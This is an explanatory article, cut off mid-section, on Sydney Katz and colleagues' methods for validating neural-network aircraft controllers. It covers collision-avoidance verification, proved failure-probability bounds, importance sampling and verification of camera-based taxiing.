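# Sydney Katz on validating learned systems in safety-critical settings

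## Who Katz is and why she holds that testing is not enough

Sydney M. Katz is an aerospace engineer who studies validation, which means establishing before deployment how far a system will behave as intended in its operating environment. The systems she studies are mostly aircraft that contain neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many numerical parameters that a computer adjusts until the function fits a set of examples. She took her doctorate in Stanford University's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics under Mykel Kochenderfer, and defended her thesis, *Safe machine learning-based perception via closed-loop analysis*, on 26 April 2023. When she later gave the webinar *AI Safety*, on how engineers argue that a system is safe enough to use, Stanford introduced her as a postdoctoral researcher in its Intelligent Systems Laboratory. Stanford lists her as teaching its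 course on validating safety-critical systems in the winter of 2025–2026, and she wrote a textbook on the subject with three co-authors.

Outside the university, Katz has worked at Reliable Robotics, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and NASA, according to *Valgo*, a profile published by Y Combinator, which invests in the company. The profile lists her as co-founder and chief technology officer of Valgo, which was founded in 2025 and uses simulations of autonomous trucks and robots to estimate losses for insurers.

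All ten publications listed at the end of her defence have co-authors, including Kochenderfer in every case. Most of the positions attributed to Katz are therefore shared with her co-authors.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Her most frequent example is a computer on board one aircraft (the ownship) that tracks another (the intruder) and advises a manoeuvre when the two come into conflict. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* by Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), the event to prevent is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the aircraft are simultaneously less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically.

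Their networks loosely imitate the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems for crewed and uncrewed aircraft whose advice comes from a large table of scores. Engineers built the table by modeling an encounter as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The version Katz and colleagues use penalizes an NMAC more heavily than an alert. Dynamic programming then works backwards from later rewards to earlier choices to compute a score Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. In flight, the computer looks up the current state and issues the action with the highest score.

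The table was too large for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, studied the table for ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, in the form that advises turns. It has seven variables: the distance between the aircraft, the intruder's bearing and heading, the two speeds, the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. On a grid these make 120 million points, and each point holds five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak and strong turns to either side. The resulting 600 million numbers take up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers thinned out a table 180 times larger. Modern hardware could store this easily, but certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that older equipment could handle anything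 under 120 megabytes. The neural network they trained to reproduce the scores needed 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size.

The network approximates the table, and its advice differs in some states. When trained with a penalty designed to preserve the table's choices, it gave the same advice in 90 to 94% of the states where the table advised a turn, compared with 72 to 74% under an ordinary squared-error penalty. The network still did better than the table on most measures in millions of simulated encounters. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network smoothing out artefacts of the grid.

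So the case for the network rested on simulation. An engineer could list everything the table will ever advise, because a computer can visit all 120 million of its points and the system uses the nearest point for anything in between. But the network returns an answer for any combination of inputs in a continuous range, and there are too many combinations to check one by one.

### What simulation leaves out

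Katz began her defence from the premise that automating a safety-critical system takes significant validation even without machine learning. Learning adds complexity. To show how much, she wrote out a network on a slide as an ordinary formula. The network has one input, x, and ten units in two layers of five. Each unit sums its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The formula nests terms like max(1.2x − 1.41, 0) inside other terms of the same kind and runs for about a dozen lines.

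Anyone can calculate the value of that formula at a chosen x, but it is much harder to tell by reading it whether the value ever exceeds some limit. The formula on the slide is also only a toy example. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses an ACAS Xu compression that consists of 45 networks with 300 units each. Julian and colleagues point out that the number of straight-line pieces in such a function can grow exponentially with the number of layers. That is a large part of why a deep network can replace a huge table, and it is also why an engineer can't check it by inspection.

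Katz concludes in the thesis abstract that the first uses of machine learning in aircraft and cars will probably be confined to jobs that traditional automation cannot do alone. She focuses on one such job, interpreting camera images, which human operators now do by eye.

If nobody can read the function, the natural alternative is to run it many times. Katz and colleagues hold that good performance in Monte Carlo simulation, which tests a large number of randomly drawn scenarios, is "not enough to guarantee" safe actions in every scenario. The same problem arises on a small scale in one of their own plots, which shows the network's advice as coloured regions. One region appears to consist entirely of "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", but the plotting program evaluated the network at a finite number of points, so a patch of different advice could sit between them. To rule that out,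 they ran a neural network verification tool, which computes what outputs a network can give for every input in a stated region. They also report that their closed-loop analysis found a bounds error in how the networks' policy had been generated, which they thought would otherwise have been easy to overlook.

The view that testing is not enough combines two claims that need different support. The first is that a finite sample cannot guarantee anything about an infinite set of cases. This is a matter of logic, and no one seriously disputes it. The second is that testing in practice misses failures an engineer would want to know about. This is an empirical claim, and the best evidence for it in the case of ACAS Xu comes from outside Katz's group.

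Bak and Tran analyzed the early ACAS Xu networks under favorable conditions, assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from the collision states to look for starting points that lead there, and usually found some within a minute. The collisions also happened when they replayed those starting points on the original networks.

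For comparison, they ran simulations from random starting states in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. They ran a hundred batches for each of two kinds of encounter. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. With the aircraft also converging vertically, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the hundred batches had none. In all seven of those collisions the ownship was slow, never above 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with the ownship at 964 feet per second.

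The earlier evaluation, which included sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in ten thousand. But as Bak and Tran note, it could not show whether the noise or the network caused these near-collisions.

Defenders of simulation can fairly object that Bak and Tran drew speeds and angles uniformly over the whole operating range, whereas real traffic is distributed very differently. A collision that requires a very unusual pair of speeds may never occur, and a regulator may care more about how often aircraft collide than about whether a collision is conceivable. Katz and colleagues partly agree. They criticise earlier analyses for marking a whole system as unsafe even when the probability of reaching an unsafe state is extremely low, and their 2021 paper computes upper bounds on that probability instead. But unlike defenders of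 simulation, they want a limit that the true probability cannot exceed under the stated model, and a sample average does not supply one.

### One output or the whole loop

A verification tool avoids the sampling problem because it covers every input in a region. But someone still has to decide what to verify, so verification alone does not show that the aircraft is safe.

In the example Katz gave at her defence, an intruder aircraft is above the ownship. A designer might require the network to advise a descent whenever the intruder is above and both aircraft are in level flight. This is an open-loop property, which concerns one run of the network and requires the output to lie in an allowed set Y for every input in a set X. On her slides, Katz puts a question mark beside this rule. She then shows a whole encounter, with a "Climb!" among a string of "Descend!" advisories, and replaces the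 rule with "The aircraft should not collide."

The second statement is a closed-loop property. The closed loop is the cycle in which sensors, perception, controller and environment affect one another over time. The controller turns an estimate of the situation into an action. Each state follows from the previous state and the action chosen there, and the property holds if no sequence of states from any permitted start enters the unsafe set. To check this, the analyst needs not only the network's outputs but also a model of how aircraft respond to advice and how intruders move.

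The two can differ widely. Taken literally, the descent rule applies even to an intruder 8,000 feet overhead, where descending only produces a needless alert. The rule also stops applying as soon as the intruder leaves level flight. Suppose the ownship follows the rule and descends at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and the intruder then starts descending at 90 feet per second. The gap closes at 65 feet per second, so 650 feet of separation are gone in ten seconds, even though the network complied with the rule while it applied.

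The history of the ACAS Xu networks supports this. Guy Katz, a different researcher, and his colleagues used their verification tool Reluplex to prove several open-loop properties of the networks, such as that the system always issues an alert when an intruder is directly ahead. Other groups proved the same properties with other tools, and the networks became a standard benchmark. Sydney Katz and her colleagues call these proofs a step towards certification, but object that a human designer had picked the properties without considering how the system behaves over time.

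Bak and Tran's collisions come from that same benchmark. In one, the intruder is catching up from behind and the ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network commands a turn that takes it back into that path. This particularly worries Bak and Tran because the usual safety measure compares the number of NMACs with and without the system across many simulations, so a system can score well and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

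Another collision takes 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before the end, the advice flips from a weak left turn to a strong right one, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −π to π. Those two numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. A rule about single outputs would cover this case only if its author had anticipated it, whereas the requirement "no collision" covers it even if nobody did.

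None of this shows that the ACAS X systems in service are flawed. The networks were proposed as a way to compress an early prototype, and the networks in Katz's 2021 paper belong to an open-source imitation.

### The validation problem in general form

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, puts all of this into one framework. The user supplies a system and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid. An algorithm then returns examples of failure, a probability of failure, or a proof that certain failures cannot occur.

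In collision avoidance, the system is the network together with the models of the two aircraft. Katz and colleagues write the specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. They let N stand for "the aircraft are in a near mid-air collision (NMAC)" and write F N for "eventually N". An encounter is safe if F N is false.

The order of the book's topics follows from the framework. The book first covers how to set up a validation problem, which Katz's Stanford University course, *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, breaks down into fitting a model, checking the model, and writing down the properties. It then covers sampling methods, including falsification, which searches for any scenario that violates the specification, and the estimation of failure probabilities. Next are formal methods such as reachability analysis, which computes all the states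 a system could enter from given starting states. The book ends with explainability and with runtime monitoring, which continues after deployment. The other three authors, Kochenderfer, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, had already covered some of these topics with two colleagues in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which reviews methods that treat the system as a black box.

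A free PDF of *Algorithms for Validation* was circulating by 2025, when a speaker at JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language, applied the book's algorithms to a pair of aircraft. The trade listing for the 442-page MIT Press hardback (2026) gave its publication date as about 10 November 2026.

Katz appears to see value in simulation, since sampling takes up a good part of both the book and the course, but she opposes relying on it alone. In a 2022 talk at the University of Edinburgh's *Governance Node Seminar*, she and Corso went through the strengths and limits of each approach, using a camera-guided taxiing aircraft as the example. They argued that regulators should require a wide variety of verification and validation techniques before certifying an autonomous system.

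## Proved bounds and sampled estimates of failure

Reachability analysis gives a yes-or-no answer about a closed loop, which works badly once the model includes chance. In the collision avoidance model that Katz and colleagues used in 2021, an aircraft told to climb accelerates downwards with probability 0.2 each second. Ten wrong responses in a row have a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Reachability analysis treats that sequence like any other, so if it ends in a collision, the whole system counts as unsafe.

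An analyst can avoid this verdict by restricting the accelerations in the model, and earlier groups proved that aircraft never collide under such restrictions. But the proof covers only aircraft that stay within them. Katz and colleagues argue that as the restrictions loosen, some unlucky pattern of accelerations probably leads to a collision. They therefore kept the probabilities in the model and computed an upper bound on the chance of an NMAC.

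### Bounding the probability cell by cell

Each state consists of the intruder's relative altitude (up to 8,000 feet above or below), the vertical rate of each aircraft (up to 100 feet per second up or down), the time left before the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally (up to 40 seconds), and the previous advisory. Each of the nine possible previous advisories has its own network, which takes the other four variables as inputs and has five hidden layers of 25 units and nine output scores.

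With a finite list of states, calculating the failure probability would be routine. Every unsafe state gets probability one, and every other state gets the average of its possible successors' probabilities, weighted by how likely each successor is. Because the states are continuous, Katz and colleagues divided their range into boxes called cells. For each cell c, the neural network verification tool ReluVal finds the set A_c of advisories the network could give somewhere in the cell. This set contains one advisory for a cell well inside a "climb" region and at least two for a cell on the border between two regions.

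Two pessimistic assumptions make the cells usable. The first is that the aircraft always receives the worst advisory in A_c, even if the network gives it only in one corner of the cell. The second concerns where the aircraft goes next. The points of a cell spread over several next cells, and the calculation sends all of them to the worst one. In a toy example with an agent sliding around near a pit, one possible move leads to cells with failure probabilities between 0.03 and 0.13, and the calculation uses 0.13. The bound for each cell is then

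Pr(c) = max over a in A_c of Σ T(c′ | c, a) Pr(c′)

where the sum runs over the next cells c′, and T(c′ | c, a) is the probability of moving from c to c′ after advisory a, adjusted for the second assumption. Cells that overlap the NMAC region have Pr(c) = 1. Dynamic programming fills in the rest, from the moment the aircraft meet back to the start of the encounter 40 seconds earlier. Both assumptions can only raise the result, so the final number is an overapproximation, a probability deliberately made too large so that the true one cannot exceed it.

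Overapproximation error builds up over the 40 steps, and the first bound was too loose to be useful. Katz and colleagues began with a reduced problem in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. They chose that rate because early trials had shown the most overapproximation error at high vertical rates. Starting from one large cell, they split every cell in which the network could give more than one advisory, down to a minimum size. This produced small cells along the borders between advisories and large ones elsewhere. The resulting upper bound on the probability of failure was 1.0, which holds for any system.

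The remaining error came mostly from the second assumption, because even when a large cell has a single advisory, the method still assumes that all its points move to the worst neighbour. So they added a rule that splits a cell during the dynamic programming if the next cells for any one outcome differ in failure probability by more than a threshold. In the toy example the difference is 0.10. A last rule splits cells in which the choice of advisory strongly affects the risk.

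| Where cells split | Cells | Time on 5 cores | Bound 40 seconds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the advice varies | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also where next cells differ by over 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where advisories differ in risk by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

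The last rule quadrupled the computing time for a small improvement, possibly because the initial splitting had already dealt with most of the error that the rule targets. Dividing the whole space into cells of the minimum size would have produced 236 million cells.

The full problem, with the intruder's vertical rate free to vary, took about ten days on nine processor cores. The highest bound for any starting cell was 0.0605.

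### What the figure of 0.0605 means

In that cell, the intruder is about 660 feet below the ownship and descending at about 78 feet per second, while the ownship descends at almost 100. If neither changed its rate, the ownship would pass through the intruder's altitude after about 30 seconds, ten seconds before the two meet horizontally. The probability of an NMAC from there is at most 0.0605, and no other start at 40 seconds has a higher bound. When both aircraft begin in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

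The bound covers only what happens once aircraft are in such an encounter, so these figures are not accident rates, which would also depend on how often such encounters occur. The bound also holds only for the assumed dynamics, which Katz and colleagues deliberately made harsh. Besides the wrong responses, the ownship reacts to each advisory a second late, and the intruder accelerates up, down or not at all with equal probability, without trying to avoid a collision.

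To see how loose the bound was, they compared it with 1,000 Monte Carlo simulations from various points in the state space. In the encounters they plotted, the bound was never below the simulated probability and stayed close to it. They also checked the original lookup table under the same dynamics and found probabilities slightly lower than the network's. Much of the 0.0473 therefore seems to come from the harsh model of pilots and intruders, and only a little from replacing the table with a network. The comparison is fairly coarse, because even 1,000 runs from one starting point would leave a standard error of about 0.006 on a probability of 0.04.

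A ceiling of about one in seventeen would not persuade a regulator that a collision avoidance system is good enough, and Katz and colleagues do not claim that it would. They expect more computing power to tighten it. The calculation is already useful for finding faults. It exposed the bounds error in the networks' policy, and its map of high-risk cells shows where the policy may need adjusting.

The main obstacle is the number of inputs. Dividing each of four inputs into ten intervals makes 10,000 cells, but doing the same for a hundred inputs makes 10¹⁰⁰. Splitting cells only where necessary helps a lot in practice, but the worst case is still exponential in the number of inputs. Katz and colleagues say that the method will not scale well to controllers that take images as input.

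### Estimating failure from samples

Sampling methods avoid the cells by running a simulator. The textbook by Kochenderfer and colleagues includes two sampling tasks, falsification and failure probability estimation. In both, disturbances such as sensor errors or a pilot's slow response make the runs random. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) write d(x | s) for the probability density of disturbance x when the system is in state s. They give each finished run r a score f(r) that rises as the run comes closer to failure, and the run fails if f(r) reaches a threshold γ. For two aircraft, the score could be the negative of the smallest distance between them.

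In falsification, an adversary picks disturbances to push f(r) up to γ, using optimization, path planning or reinforcement learning. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes this from searching for the most likely failure, in which the adversary also tries to maximize p(r), the probability density of the whole run. One failing run proves that the simulated system can fail and gives the designer something to fix, but a search that finds no failures proves very little. Delecki and colleagues add that these methods tend to converge on a single failure, often the most likely or most severe, and miss the others.

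To learn how often the system fails, the simplest method is direct Monte Carlo. The analyst draws N runs from the assumed distribution and takes the fraction that fail:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[f(rᵢ) ≥ γ]

The bracket equals one for a failed run and zero otherwise. If the true probability p is small, the relative standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(Np), so precision depends on the number of failures in the sample.

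Suppose a system fails once in a million runs. Estimating that rate with an error of 10% requires 100 expected failures (Np = 100), or 100 million runs. At one second each on a single processor, those runs would take more than three years.

A team that only wants an upper limit can stop sooner. If p were one in a million, three million runs would pass without a failure only about 5% of the time, because (1 − p)^N is then about e⁻³. So after three million clean runs, the team can say with 95% confidence that p is at most one in a million, but not whether it is just under that or a thousand times smaller. A single failure in those runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million. Even with a perfect simulator, a 95% limit can be wrong by chance, whereas the cell-based bound is certain to hold if its model is right.

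Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures common on purpose and then correcting for it. The analyst draws runs from a different distribution q, called the proposal, and weights each failure by how much more or less likely it was under the real distribution p:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(rᵢ) 1[f(rᵢ) ≥ γ], where w(r) = p(r)/q(r)

The aircraft responds wrongly with probability 0.2 each second. If a failure means ten wrong responses in ten seconds, direct sampling would need about ten million runs to see one. If the proposal raises the chance of a wrong response to 0.8, about 107 runs in every thousand fail. Each failure has weight (0.2/0.8)¹⁰, a little under one in a million, so the weighted average over all the runs is about 0.2¹⁰, the true failure probability. A thousand runs give an error of about 9%, which direct sampling would need more than a billion runs to match.

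In the example, q is easy to design because anyone can see what a failure looks like. Real systems fail in ways that nobody has listed. The estimate is unbiased only if q gives nonzero probability to every failure that is possible under p. If q leaves out one kind of failure, the estimate is too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

Delecki and colleagues therefore train the proposal, a neural network that chooses a distribution of disturbances based on the current state. The network has to learn only what to do at one moment, not how to plan a whole run. The ideal proposal would draw only failing runs, in proportion to their real probability, but finding those runs is the original problem. The algorithm works towards this ideal by drawing new runs from the current proposal, accepting or rejecting each one according to its weight, and adjusting the network to make the accepted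 runs more likely. Since almost every early run is safe, it also replaces the sharp line between safe and failed with a smooth curve, so that near-failures also count to some degree.

In one test by Delecki and colleagues, a simple controller balanced a pendulum upright while random torques pushed it. All 200 direct samples they plotted were safe, but the 200 runs from the trained proposal included falls in both directions. They report more accurate estimates on four test systems than direct Monte Carlo and earlier importance sampling methods gave.

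### Turning samples into design requirements

Before any of this, a designer often needs to know how good a component must be. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023), Katz, Corso and colleagues studied this question for a camera system that detects intruder aircraft. They described the system by its horizontal field of view and the two intercepts of a straight line that gives the probability of detection at each distance. With intercepts at a probability of 1.0 and a distance of 1,000 metres, the camera detects an intruder 500 metres away half the time. Moving the distance intercept to 3,000 metres raises this to 83%. In their model, the camera cannot detect an intruder at 200 metres or less, or at 1,000 metres or more.

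The researchers wanted to find every combination of two intercepts and a field of view for which the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) stays below 0.3 in simulated encounters. They tested a grid of 21 values for each intercept and eight fields of view from 30 to 100 degrees, running 10,000 encounters for each of the 3,528 combinations. They used the results of these 35 million encounters as the reference answer for studying how few encounters would have been enough.

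Two existing techniques each solve part of the problem. A Gaussian process, which fits a smooth surface to noisy measurements, can use results from one camera to estimate the risk of similar cameras. But it uses a fixed number of runs on every combination it tests, including obviously bad ones. A threshold bandit chooses one run at a time, so it can concentrate on combinations that look safe or that it has hardly tried, but it doesn't share results between similar cameras. The "smoothing bandits" of Katz and colleagues choose runs one at a time and also share results. Ten safe runs for one camera count as fewer than ten for a similar camera. The algorithm learns from the data how far to share, so it shares less where the risk changes quickly.

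The algorithm adds a combination to the safe set once there is 95% confidence that its failure probability is below the threshold. On a simpler pendulum problem, the new method identified most of the safe set after 500 runs, while the full grid took 4.41 million. The sharing distance there was set by hand, and after 2,000 runs the set included two unsafe combinations. With learned sharing, the method was the most efficient of those tested on both the pendulum and the aircraft, and at least 95% of the combinations it accepted were safe according to the grid.

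A designer can use the resulting set as a target, but it is an estimate, and up to one in twenty of the accepted cameras may be unsafe. The threshold of 0.3 also makes the task much easier than certification would be. Under the paper's rule, without using results from neighbouring cameras, accepting a camera takes eight runs without a failure at a threshold of 0.3, and three million at a threshold of one in a million.

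### Choosing between proof and sampling

The cell-based proof takes more computation as the number of inputs rises. The error formula for direct Monte Carlo does not include the number of inputs, so using a camera image adds only the computation the simulator needs to produce it. However, direct sampling needs many runs when failures are rare. Importance sampling reduces that number, but its variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of random quantities in a run unless the proposal is very good.

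Proved bounds and sampled estimates also require different access to the system. The verification tool needs the network's weights to find A_c, and the dynamic programming needs explicit transition probabilities. Direct sampling needs only a simulator that accepts inputs and returns outcomes, so a manufacturer could have a system tested without revealing its design. Importance sampling also requires the likelihood of each disturbance to compute the importance weights.

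The networks also have to be small. In 2021, Katz and colleagues wrote that verification tools worked best on small networks with simple architectures, and their own networks had 125 hidden units each. Better tools would allow larger networks, but the number of cells would still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

A proof takes extra effort, but the resulting figure of 0.0605 applies to every start 40 seconds out, including the worst one, and nobody had to guess in advance which start that was.

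Katz and her co-authors recommend the cell-based method for controllers with few inputs, typically physical quantities such as altitude and speed. For large systems they use sampling because, as Corso writes in the thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, formal verification does not scale well enough for large autonomous systems. The JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), which applied the textbook's algorithms to two aircraft, included both approaches. The speaker searched for sensor errors that make the controller cause a collision and estimated their probability by sampling, then computed reachable sets assuming that the noise stays within fixed limits.

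## Models of the environment and of perception

The bound of 0.0605 on the chance of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) assumes that an aircraft responds wrongly to a "climb" advisory with probability 0.2 each second. If the real figure were 0.4, ten wrong responses in a row would be about a thousand times more likely (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the proof would not reveal the mistake. Sampling has the same weakness. The simulator draws its runs from the same assumed probabilities, so more runs make the estimate more precise but can't show that those probabilities are wrong.

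Katz's course and the textbook by Kochenderfer and colleagues both cover the model before any validation algorithm. Fitting a model means adjusting it until it matches recorded data or expert judgement, and checking it means comparing its output with evidence about the real system. Katz's papers show how hard both can be.

### Encounter models

In collision avoidance, the environment model is usually an encounter model, a probabilistic description of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. Engineers built the model for crewed aircraft in the United States from nine months of radar data containing almost 400,000 encounters. In 2019, no such data existed for urban air taxis, which were not yet in service.

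Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, used an expert's judgement instead. The expert picks the more realistic of two sets of simulated landings that begin from the same starting points. Each set comes from a reward function that favours landing and penalizes acceleration, jerk (a change in acceleration) and speed close to the ground. The researchers fixed the landing reward so that the expert would not waste time on aircraft that never land. They then used the expert's answers to work out the relative weights of the three penalties. Because the expert could make mistakes, each answer makes some weights more probable without ruling any out. The finished model chooses actions at random but favours those with a higher expected reward, so it produces a variety of landings.

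This took only a few minutes of the expert's time. But until air taxis fly in large numbers, nobody can check the model against real traffic, and any collision rate computed with it depends on one person's idea of a realistic landing.

### A runway that no one can define in pixels

Cameras make modelling harder, because the model also has to describe what the camera would see. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. A camera on the right wing supplies images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, the angle between its direction and the runway's. A simple rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ, so an aircraft five metres off the centre line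 and pointing straight ahead steers 3.7 degrees back towards it. The researchers wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, which extends ten metres either side of the centre line, and that it ends up near the middle.

Existing cell-based methods would work if the controller received p and θ directly, but the network receives an image of 8 by 16 pixels, and 128 inputs are far too many to divide into cells. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so the proof only needs to cover the images that look like a runway. Nobody can write down that set as limits on pixel values.

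Researchers had mostly avoided this problem by starting from a real image and allowing a small amount of noise. That approach leaves out skid marks and changes in lighting, which alter many pixels together.

Katz and colleagues instead trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Their generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers called latent variables, each between −1 and 1, and returns an 8×16 image. The latent variables have no preset meaning. They account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

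The training data were 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Most verification tools need networks with a simple structure, so the researchers trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy the first generator's images. They also tried training a small network directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to produce only views between the dashes.

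They then connected the generator's output to the controller's input, forming a single network with four inputs and the image as an internal layer. They divided position and heading into 128 intervals each, giving 16,384 cells. For every cell, a verification tool computed the smallest and largest steering angles that could result from any position and heading in the cell and any values of the latent variables. They then used these limits and the equations of motion to list the cells that the aircraft could enter next.

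The aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. For starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below ten degrees, the set of reachable states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre line, and the aircraft stays there. Simulated runs with both real and generated images had also ended near the centre, but they covered only nine starting positions.

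### How far the runway guarantee reaches

The guarantee covers every image the generator can make and no others. To estimate what it leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make. They used Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. A distance of one could mean that a single pixel has changed from white to black, or that all 128 pixels are off by about 9% of that range. Their recall metric is the fraction of training images within a chosen distance of a generated one. For the generator they used, even the worst match differed from its training image only by a slight change in the angle of the line at the runway's edge.

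However, two images can be close without producing the same steering angle. The controller came from a 2020 study by Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, who found sequences of image noise that could make a network steer the aircraft off the runway. That finding is compatible with the proof, because the generator may not be able to make the noisy images. Katz and colleagues left combining noise with generated variation to future work.

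The recall metric also uses the same images that trained the generator, so a good score is weak evidence about other parts of the runway and even weaker evidence about rain or dusk. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft covers 200 metres in 40 seconds. The claim that it then stays near the centre line indefinitely assumes that the rest of the runway looks like the stretch in the training data.

After the first verification results showed that the generator often made images with artefacts when a latent variable was near the end of its range, Katz and colleagues cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36% of the possible latent pairs from the proof. The cut is defensible, since a proof need not cover images that no camera would record, and recall did not get significantly worse. But the researchers chose it after seeing the verification results, and their evidence that they lost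 no realistic images is again based on a distance between pixels.

### Later work on image-based control

The proof also depends on how often the controller updates its steering. The taxi study assumed one update a second. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, repeated the analysis at other rates with a similar method. They could verify 90% of the state space as safe at one update a second, 76% at ten and none at a hundred. Faster updates normally improve control, but they make safety harder to prove because the analysis adds some overapproximation error at every step.

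Their own method treats steering as continuous. It replaces the network in each cell with a linear formula plus a margin for error, and it verified 84% of the state space. But the margins came from samples. When the researchers tried to confirm them with verification tools, the tools timed out or crashed on about 80% of the cells and found outputs outside the margin in a few others. Widening the margins by 10% reduced the verified share only to 83%, though most of the cells still lacked a formal check.

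Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, object to the latent variables. Because these have no physical meaning, an analyst has to allow them a wide range, and the proof must then cover many images the camera would never produce. Their "world model", here a network that stands in for the camera, has no latent variables and produces exactly one image for each physical state.

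They also train it differently, penalizing errors most heavily in the pixels that influence the controller and adding a penalty whenever the controller would act differently on the generated image than on the real one. Their results show why pixel distance is a poor test. On a benchmark in which a car has to climb a hill, adding the second penalty made the images slightly less accurate (the mean squared error rose from 0.0023 to 0.0029) but reduced the average error in the controller's action from 0.248 to 0.018.

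Across four simulated benchmarks, the new model gave bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a generator with latent variables. Part of this improvement may have a drawback, because the view in the taxi study also depends on how far along the runway the aircraft is, which p and θ do not record. A model that makes one image for each p and θ would have to leave out that variation or take distance along the runway as another input. Geng and colleagues also say that their certificates hold only for the system with the artificial camera. They measured how closely it resembles the real camera, but they have no proof that the certificates carry over to the real one.

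Other groups calculate the image from a camera's geometry and a three-dimensional model of the scene, according to the survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025). This avoids a learned generator, but someone has to model the scene, and one such analysis took about an hour for a synthetic road environment with up to 800 triangle edges.

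In another approach, which does not model images, the analyst states how far the network's estimate may differ from the true state, proves that the rest of the system is safe within those limits, and uses data to check, but not prove, that the network's errors stay within them. One group used such "perception contracts" to find the lighting conditions and sun angles in which an automated landing is safe. Mitra and colleagues conclude that when a model of perception comes from a fixed set of recorded data, the assurance holds only while the deployed system stays within a narrow range of operating conditions.

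### Designing perception around risky errors

A model of perception errors can also help before there is a finished system to verify. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that some errors matter much more than others. Katz called this the work's "key insight" at her defence.

In their first example, a controller uses a camera to keep a pendulum upright. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to the right. If the perception system reports 0.4, the controller still pushes the pendulum back to the left. If it reports zero, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Both errors are 0.2 radians, so ordinary training with a squared-error penalty penalizes them equally.

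To tell them apart, Corso and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a random error. In state s, an error ε occurs with some assumed probability, and the controller acts on s + ε instead of s. This removes the images from the problem, so they can use dynamic programming to calculate the distribution of future costs Z(s, ε) that follows from making error ε now. For the pendulum, the cost is its angle from the vertical at the end of a run.

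The next step is to reduce this distribution to one number. The average would do if the error model were accurate, but the designer has to choose it before the new perception system exists. Corso and colleagues therefore use conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≥ VaR_α(X)]

The value at risk, VaR_α(X), is the smallest level that the cost X stays at or below with probability at least α. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and α is 0.9, the value at risk is 90 and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is 95, the average of the worst tenth. When α is zero, the CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one, it approaches the worst case. The risk of an error is ρ(s, ε) = CVaR_α[Z(s, ε)].

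Corso and colleagues use this risk in two ways. One is to add it to the training penalty, with a factor λ that sets its importance:

penalty = ordinary error + λρ(s, ε)

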